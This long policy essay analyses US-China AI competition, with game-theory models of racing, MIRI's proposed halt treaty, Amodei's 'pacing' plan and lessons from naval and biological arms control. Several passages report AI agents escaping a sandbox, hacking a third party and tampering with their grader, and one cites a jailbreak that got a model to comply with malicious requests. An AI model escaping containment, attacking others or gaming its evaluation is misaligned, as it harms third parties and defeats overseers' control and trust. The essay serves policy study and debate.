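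A race would make the problem harder to solve by diverting staff and money from safety research, encouraging secrecy and discouraging American and Chinese researchers from working together. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing would leave less time to study each generation of models. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to learn from each generation before a more capable one replaced it.

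Those who favour speed reply that safety researchers need capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. But they point out that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and a failed test is useful only if the developer can afford to stop. They also list four catastrophes that well-aligned AI would not by itself prevent:

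- a government or small group using AI to seize power
- a preventive war
- a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse
- a gradual transfer of decisions to machines until people no longer have a say

Nobody has measured how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at everything. Concern is therefore common among specialists, but their estimates could all be too high or too low.

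### How competition wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how rivals who all fear a disaster can still cause one. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

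Unlike pure profit-seekers, teams may also dislike losing to each other. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e. At e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when

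s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. At this point no team can do better by changing its own precautions alone.

When two fully hostile teams compete and μ, the importance of skill relative to skimping on safety, is 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. A larger μ also reduces the danger, because skill then matters more and teams gain less by skimping on safety.

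In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. An agreement that required countries to report their progress without slowing it could therefore do harm. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that rivals who coordinate could agree to take more precautions than competition would allow.

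The model assumes that the first AI decides the whole outcome and that precautions always slow development, so its percentages are not forecasts. It also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Governments may sometimes have that preference. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials could revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

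### Two games with different temptations

Supporters and sceptics often disagree about whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or in an assurance game like the one behind the NSCAI's nuclear pledges. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced, so a promise to hold back is worth little without a way to detect and respond to a breach. In an assurance game, each country races only because it fears the other will, so reassurance can be enough.

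Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' view that they face a prisoner's dilemma, then revise the payoffs in three steps. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Step | Both hold back | Both race | Race alone | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
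| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The last row is an assurance game. The row above it is not quite one, because racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the final step, in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They justify this partly by the good that cooperation could do, but the sceptics think cooperation on that scale is impossible. *Who's Driving?* (2025) makes a formal case for optimism, arguing that shared investment in safety becomes more valuable as more developers join, so suitable rules could make cooperation the best choice whatever others do.

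A second weakness is the assumption that the dangers of racing lower the payoff only when both sides race. A country that raced alone could also lose control of its AI, which would harm everyone.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two evenly matched rivals compete for a prize worth 1. If both hold back, or both race, each gets half. If only one races, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. If there is a catastrophe, both get nothing.

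Mutual restraint still carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, so its expected value to each side is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The expected value of racing alone is 0.8 × (1 − r), where r is the risk of catastrophe from racing. For simplicity, r is the same whether one country races or both do. Racing alone has the higher expected value unless r exceeds about 41%.

| Risk from racing | Both hold back | Both race | Race alone | Hold back alone |
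|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.475 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

At a 20% risk, both countries do better under mutual restraint than in a race (a payoff of 0.475 against 0.40), but each would do even better by cheating while the other kept its word (0.64). The game is therefore still a prisoner's dilemma, even though the danger is real and shared and both governments understand it. This holds for any risk between 5% and 41%.

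At 50%, a country no longer gains by cheating on a rival that holds back, so the game becomes an assurance game. Fear can still lead both countries to race, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 0.25 by racing and only 0.10 by holding back. With these numbers, a government should race if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is racing.

In the example, proof of a shared danger settles the case for limits only when the danger is extreme. When the danger falls in the wide middle range, both countries have a reason to sign an agreement and a reason to cheat on it. Supporters of limits sometimes write as if proof of a shared danger were always enough.

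Detection can close that gap. Suppose that at a 20% risk, inspectors sometimes catch a cheating country early enough for the other to join the race on equal terms. A country caught this way gets 0.40 instead of 0.64, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time exceeds about 69%.

The temptation to race depends as much on the prize as on the risk. If a lone racer could get only 0.6 of the prize, because others would soon copy or steal its advances, a risk of 21% would be enough to remove the temptation. If it could take everything, the risk would have to exceed 52%. People who expect AI to bring world domination therefore have more reason to fear cheating than people who expect a temporary advantage, even if both groups agree about the danger.

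### The most demanding proposal

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. This goes much further than the pacing that the heads of some AI companies have called for.

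The agreement would prohibit anyone from training a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs above 10²² would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These limits are strict even by the standards of 2025, since DeepSeek's R1, released that January, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 at the time) in a facility that the coalition monitors. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could exempt narrow systems such as those in self-driving cars.

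A cap on computing would not work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, developers could reach the same capability after three years with 1/27 of the computing. The agreement therefore also bans research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea.

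The enforcement terms are just as severe. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, a member may respond with sabotage, the seizure of chips or, as a last resort, a military strike, and other members promise not to retaliate. A country may leave after 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This requirement would address the R Street Institute's worry about a party that withdraws and builds quickly, but it would also make withdrawal nearly worthless to the United States.

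Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They say it would also forgo useful advances, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable and think a race carries greater risks, including authoritarian rule.

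The loss of the American lead might be less complete than that admission suggests. A cap well below the level of the best American model would stop Chinese developers from legally training one of the same size, which a freeze at that level would allow. American companies could continue to use theirs. But the United States would lose the ability to use its greater computing power to make further advances and widen its lead. Theft or leaks could also erase its advantage in existing models, and there would be no new ones to replace them.

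How to share power within the coalition is a harder problem for Washington. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. Neither could be outvoted, but a government suspected of cheating could block a special inspection of its own sites. Each country would still have its intelligence agencies. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* instead has a council of 15 states that approves inspections by majority vote. Neither China nor the United States could veto an inspection under that system, and the lack of a US veto would strengthen the sovereignty objection.

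MIRI calls the thresholds in its draft agreements guesses. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign such an agreement. They suggest working up to it in stages, starting with joint declarations, emergency channels and advance notice of large training runs. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Neither country gives up any capability by taking it, so it is weak evidence of whether they would take the later ones.

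### If the risk is small

Mutual limits lose most of their appeal if racing is only slightly more dangerous than restraint. With the payoffs from the worked example, the sceptics' arithmetic in the previous section puts the highest tolerable chance of undetected cheating at about 60% if racing carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, 24% if it carries a 20% risk and 8% if it carries a 10% risk. Anyone who shares McBride and Thierer's low estimate of the danger should therefore probably reject MIRI's agreement too, however well it works.

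The case for limits depends on how much of the danger from advanced AI an agreement would remove. The surveys and expert guesses that supporters cite mostly concern the total danger, so they do not settle this. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable however slowly it was developed, slowing down only postpones the disaster unless researchers use the time to solve the problem. If alignment turns out to be easy, even hurried developers may manage it. Limits are most valuable between these extremes, where extra time determines whether alignment succeeds.

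### If the two governments judge it differently

Suppose Washington puts the risk from racing at 50% and Beijing puts it at 20%. Both still prefer mutual restraint to a race, so both could sign an agreement in good faith. But even if the other side kept its word, Beijing would then want to cheat and Washington would not. The agreement would therefore constrain the two countries unequally, and the United States would need inspections far more than China did. If the estimates were reversed, China would have to worry about the United States cheating.

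Researchers have no accepted test for whether an advanced model is safe, and Rendall and colleagues expect even responsible developers to disagree about it. They also warn that the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. That developer could be outside the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

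### If only one government believes in the danger

A government that thinks racing adds nothing to the 5% risk has no reason to limit itself. It expects 0.475 from either a race or mutual restraint, and 0.76 from racing alone. It might still sign an agreement because it is behind and a freeze would help it, or because it intends to cheat. The one-sided constraint argument describes this situation and is strong here.

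It is less clear that China would be the country that doubts the danger. In November 2026 Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump was describing its risks as manageable, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. A speech commits Xi to little, and his may reflect China's position behind the United States more than any fear of AI. Still, on the public record, Beijing has at least as much reason to doubt Washington's commitment to restraint as Washington has to doubt Beijing's.

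A country that believes in the danger can still do better by racing if its rival is determined to race. In the worked example, where the race carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, joining has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.10 for holding back. Holding back alone makes sense only if a second racer would push the risk above 80%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they do not think any rival is certain to. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor a halt, estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months.

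Some precautions are worthwhile even then. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so rivals have an interest in sharing whatever they learn about making AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States had reason to want Soviet weapons under firm control whether or not it trusted Moscow.

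## The case for limits only from a position of American strength

A third group thinks AI is dangerous enough to slow down but distrusts Beijing almost as much as the sceptics do. Its members want the United States to secure its lead, use part of that lead to slow its own companies, and only then seek an agreement with China. Their best-known spokesman is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies he wants to slow.

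The position took shape during 2026. In January Amodei argued that restricting chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build AI more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026). Anthropic's May policy paper, *2028* (2026), called for a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese developers but not for a slowdown by American ones. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

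Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) combined the case for an American lead with the case for a slowdown. By pacing he means slowing gains in capability without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, outlines American legislation. The employees had mainly asked for an international effort, whereas Amodei starts with what American companies can do alone and treats coordination with China as the hardest part of his plan.

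### Why slow down now

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He says he changed his mind because, since the summer of 2026, AI systems had been doing much more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and capabilities had been rising much faster as a result.

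His other reason is an incident at OpenAI in July. During a test of hacking skills, with the usual safeguards switched off, a group of AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the software grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that he never explains how he reached this forecast. The incident is good evidence that current agents can pursue a goal in ways nobody wanted, but it gives little indication of how soon they could do so on that scale.

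He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### The three stages

Amodei says that the stages of his plan need not come strictly in order. Each makes a different assumption about China.

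At this stage, every frontier AI company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. The stage does not depend on what China does, because evaluators at American companies are useful whether or not Chinese companies have them.

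Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter only because the state can impose serious penalties, so he sees little force in evaluators without that backing. The proposals in the November essay partly address his objection. According to a hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), government agencies or testers they license would examine models, and the government could block a release or even a training run that carried unacceptable risk.

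**Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Miller reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. Amodei thinks regulating all American frontier companies would be even more effective, because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

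Here he assumes that China will not slow down at all. Democracies can therefore slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, which is the plan's central limit, as Bauschard describes in *The Race to What?* (2026). The plan also needs someone to measure that lead and notice in time if it is disappearing.

**Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The third stage has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. One intermediate level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which Washington and Moscow capped their missiles. A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026) quotes him as hoping for the bioweapons ban soon but expecting a joint speed limit to be "very difficult" because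 of the military incentives to move ahead.

This stage assumes that Beijing will accept limits that barely set it back in the race, but might cheat on more burdensome ones unless others can check. Checking a limit on the speed of AI development would be hard. Satellites could count missile launchers, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

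### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei ties the slowdown to the lead because the size of the lead limits how much time American developers can gain for safety work before China catches up. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If American developers slow down by a fifth while Chinese developers carry on, China catches up after 35 months, and the Americans have gained seven months for safety work. If they slow down by half, China catches up after 14 months, and the gain is still seven months.

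More generally, let L be the lead in months, f the new American speed and g the Chinese speed, both as fractions of the original American speed. While f is below g, the time gained before China draws level is

L(1 − f)/(g − f)

If China stays at full speed (g = 1), the time the United States gains by slowing down alone always equals its lead (L), whether it uses up that lead quickly or slowly. Amodei wants a year or two, so a lead of seven months, a common estimate of the present gap, would not be enough.

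If export controls cut Chinese progress by a tenth (g = 0.9) while the United States slows by a fifth, the time gained doubles to 14 months. If the controls cut Chinese progress by a fifth too, China never catches up.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that the United States could use up its whole lead. Anthropic's May paper warns that a neck-and-neck race would weaken precautions, so Washington would have to end the slowdown well before China caught up. The lead is also supposed to give the United States bargaining power, which it would lose if it used up the whole lead on safety. The plan works best if the lead grows while American companies slow down, and that depends mainly on China's supply of chips.

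### Why keep export controls while seeking an agreement

In his second essay, Amodei wants Washington to pursue coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Export controls give negotiators more time and reduce what a government could gain by breaking an agreement, since it would have fewer chips with which to exploit the breach. By the sceptics' reasoning, the United States can tolerate a higher chance of cheating if it would lose less from being cheated. An agreement, in turn, could take over from export controls as they lose their effect.

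Export controls may already be failing to preserve the American advantage. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* reports that China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on chips, in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, China could approach the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. The think-tank researcher Nick Brown argues there that cutting off the machines could preserve the American advantage into the 2030s.

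Amodei's November essay supports three bills, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act also targets China's access to chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, each licence to sell advanced AI chips to an adversary. It would also require officials to refuse licences for any chip more powerful than Nvidia's H200 (Esposito and Sergi, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, 2026). Beijing objected to a move in July to put all three into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

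The administration has been less strict. Since January 2026 it has considered H200 sales to China case by case, with a cap on volume and a 25% charge. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, which American missiles and drones need. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan adds that the American AI boom relies on many data centre components from China.

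A harder problem is giving China a reason to sign, since controls that stay in place whatever Beijing does will slow it down but offer it nothing for agreeing. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI progress in order to obtain a mutual deal. Such a threat works only if Washington is willing to hold back when China cooperates. Amodei wants the controls both to deny China chips and to support a bargain, and a president might at some point have to choose between those aims.

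### Where this view agrees with the other two

| Question | Sceptics of treaties | Limits from strength | Supporters of mutual limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is loss of control a serious danger? | Divided | Yes | Yes |
| Should the United States keep its lead? | Yes | Yes, while spending some of it on safety | Not at the price of a race |
| Should American companies slow down before China agrees to? | No | Yes, within the lead | Of limited use alone |
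| Should the United States seek binding limits with China? | No | Last, and only if it can verify them | Yes |

Amodei agrees with the sceptics that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, that an unverified promise from Beijing is no basis for restraint, and that the United States should deny China advanced chips. Much of Anthropic's May paper is close to Dodge and Hochberg's position. Amodei disagrees with the sceptics about what American companies should do in the meantime.

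In one sense his second stage is what the sceptics fear, limits that bind the United States and not China. But Congress could loosen a domestic law as soon as the lead became too small, without giving notice or waiting for an inspector's report. That makes a self-imposed limit safer than a treaty in that respect, though American companies would still not recover the progress they had given up.

Amodei agrees with supporters of mutual limits that losing control of AI would harm the winner of a race too, that commercial haste makes this more likely, and that extra time is valuable if researchers use it. He also accepts verified limits as a long-term aim. Unlike Scher and colleagues, however, he is unwilling to give up the American lead.

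### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Within hours of the September essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan. Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax". His former AI adviser, David Sacks, has argued against delay, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000 Hours in *China's AI runs on American chips*).

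*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) also argues that Amodei's proposal would hold back American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Amodei wants every powerful model to have an owner who can withdraw it, which is impossible once people have downloaded copies. China already leads in open-weight models, and users downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy is probably right about the effect on American open models, but the proposal would matter less to the leading American companies, which already keep their best models closed.

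The main reply is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, and buy training material months later at a fraction of the price. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers get less of this help.

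The article cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies held each new model back for six months to test it, Chinese developers would have no new models to learn from during that time, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

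This is a good answer to anyone who assumes China would keep up the same speed regardless. It also suggests the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement. But the estimates rest on little evidence, and holding back finished models does not slow the growth of capability inside the companies, where the July incident began.

The reply is also in tension with the rest of Amodei's plan. He wants to stop distillation, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data copied from its models by 90 to 99%. If the safeguards keep working, the American lead should grow, but Chinese developers would also rely less on American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

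### Who would profit?

Sacks also objects that the plan serves the companies that are ahead. According to The New Indian Express, he argues that the two leading developers can slow down without anyone's permission and that liability for damage already gives them a reason to build safe systems. He notes that METR, a research group Amodei names as a possible evaluator, shares investors and staff with Anthropic.

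Critics elsewhere agree about the incentives. Il Foglio calls the plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company adopts a rule it can afford, then asks the state to impose it on competitors that cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

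AI companies have a lot of money at stake in this debate. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to go public while describing a potential market of $30 trillion. By December it had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. Cheap Chinese models threaten to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so both would gain from tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, even if neither measure made AI safer.

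Companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, which gives the company a strong reason to oppose export controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the threat from China to argue for military contracts, lighter regulation and export controls. Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competition in 2018, when Facebook faced calls for tougher rules.

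Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain by self-interest alone. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Karpf answers that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

Sacks's argument about liability is weaker than his argument about incentives. The agents in the July incident attacked a third party, so OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish the company, and a lawsuit comes only after the damage. A company that slowed down alone would also risk losing business to competitors. Sacks's objection is strongest against the first stage as Anthropic now practises it, because the company chooses and pays its own examiners. The slowdown could still go ahead if a public body appointed the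 examiners and lawmakers exempted small developers.

### Would Beijing agree with a rival that wants to stay ahead?

Anthropic's May paper argues that talks on safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. Critics expect the reverse. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He would start from what both countries stand to lose. Mowshowitz, who supports export controls, also considers an aggressively adversarial framing unhelpful. China's state-backed Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

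The New Indian Express makes a similar point with a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the scenario closest to Amodei's picture, the leader slows down and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe in the trailing country ends the sprint, but cutting its chip supply does not. If the model is right, sharing evidence about incidents such as the one in July could do more for an agreement than another round of chip controls.

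Diplomacy so far does not strongly support either side. Trump and Xi agreed on their channel for AI incidents while American chip controls were in force, so the controls do not prevent all cooperation. But this kind of cooperation requires China to give up nothing.

A large American lead might also frighten Beijing into doing something worse than refusing to talk. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence and wanted to act before the advantage became permanent. This danger grows with the expected lead, so a plan to make the lead "as large as possible", in Amodei's words, increases it.

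### What is a lead worth?

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei asserts the value of a lead without showing it. Amodei writes that if Chinese projects were ahead, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained crews, which a better model does not supply by itself. Bauschard wants to know which capability the leader would have, whether the other side could counter it and how long the advantage would last.

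Anthropic's paper partly answers Bauschard's request for a specific advantage. Its clearest example is Mythos Preview, which found security flaws that the Chinese government could have exploited first if a Chinese company had built the model. This advantage covers only cyberattack and lasts until defenders repair the flaws. The paper also concedes that better models are not enough, and that a country that adopts slightly weaker ones faster could come out ahead.

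A second argument for the lead is that American developers are more careful. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are reasonable evidence about misuse but weaker evidence about loss of control, and the worst known loss-of-control incident happened at OpenAI.

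Bauschard sees a deeper inconsistency in Amodei's position. When Amodei writes about safety, he fears that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China, he assumes that it will obey whichever government owns it. Both could be true at different levels of capability. Still, the more likely the most advanced systems are to be uncontrollable, the less a government gains by having them first.

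How far the United States could safely slow down depends on what China would gain from a lead of a few months. If that lead would let China dominate its rivals, Amodei's limit is sensible and perhaps too loose. If it would only give China a temporary edge in hacking and take some sales from American companies, those companies could slow down by more than their lead, and Washington would have less reason to wait for a position of strength before negotiating.

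## What past arms control shows about cheating

The sceptics draw their historical evidence from about a century of arms treaties between hostile governments. The R Street Institute relies on two cases, Japan's exit from the interwar naval treaties and the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme under the Biological Weapons Convention. Its account is largely accurate for the Soviet case but not for the Japanese one, and neither the naval treaties nor the convention did much to disarm the United States. Russia's breach of the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, is a better example for the sceptics.

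### The naval treaties

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan could keep ten and the United States eighteen, which left Japan with about 60% of the American tonnage. Japan gave up fourteen more that it had planned or begun, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised to build no new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

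Japan seems to have kept to its allowance of capital ships while the limits applied, but it cheated on cruisers, which could not exceed 10,000 tons each. According to the anonymous military history site Weapons and Warfare, the naval staff knowingly approved changes that brought the cruiser *Nachi* to about 11,250 tons. The British Admiralty had expected spies to miss small excesses like this but considered them marginal because nobody could hide a large excess, as the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

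Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty lawfully, and the other powers had ample time to prepare. The R Street Institute says that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted construction, but Japan only gave notice that year, on 29 December, and the treaty required two years' warning. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, pointed out in his *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that the limits would stay in force until the end of 1936. He also accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan laid down the first of its giant *Yamato*-class battleships in November 1937, almost three years after giving notice.

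The American fleet was weak in those years mainly because Congress did not pay for the ships the treaties allowed. At the end of 1932 the United States had 8 heavy cruisers in commission to Japan's 12, and 10 light cruisers to Japan's 20, although the treaties entitled it to the larger cruiser force. Early in 1934 a senator calculated that by the end of 1936 the country would be 102 ships short of its allowance, while Japan would have built its full allowance.

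Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in London, later wrote that "Congress and the President, supported by the public" had prevented the naval construction, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). Stimson had an interest in defending his treaty, but the shortfall in construction supports his account.

In March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, Congress changed course and authorised a fleet of full treaty strength. That November, the act's sponsor, Carl Vinson, promised to fund five new ships for every three that Japan laid down, according to the United Press Association's *America and Japan*. Even so, the 1936 building plans did not aim to reach full treaty strength until 1942.

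Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaties also discouraged building they did not forbid, because Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might scrap. He cites a Japanese government document from September 1941 that urged war before American rearmament overtook Japan. The treaties probably did discourage some building, but this effect is hard to separate from those of the Depression and public hostility to military spending. The argument also fits poorly with another of Costlow's lessons, that arms control usually ratifies what governments have already decided.

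The promise not to fortify islands was a more direct constraint and left Guam and the Philippines poorly defended. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for the cost of retaking them. But Congress might not have paid for the bases anyway. A history from the U.S. Naval Institute also reports that the treaty limits pushed American admirals to rethink how they used carriers and submarines, which helped them in the Pacific war.

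Costlow's best evidence for the sceptics is what Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, told colleagues. He knew that American shipyards could outbuild Japan's, and said it would be to Japan's advantage "to keep them tied down" to a ratio. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a limit helps the country that is behind. But the same advantage gave Japan a reason to comply with the treaty, and it kept to its battleship limits until its leaders came to want equality.

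### The ban on biological weapons

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, its leaders had already approved a major expansion of its biological weapons programme. The country had worked on these weapons since the late 1920s, and the expanded programme would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more suitable for war. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision between 1969 and 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, dates it to the very end of 1971.

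The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975 and had no inspections. Britain's original draft had provided for on-site verification and a ban on research, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. The Soviet Union placed much of its biological weapons programme in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, where even managers did not know about the highest-level decisions.

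Other governments learned about the Soviet biological weapons programme through an accident and a defector. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Russian officials have since gone back to denying it. CISSM says nobody outside knows whether or when the programme ended.

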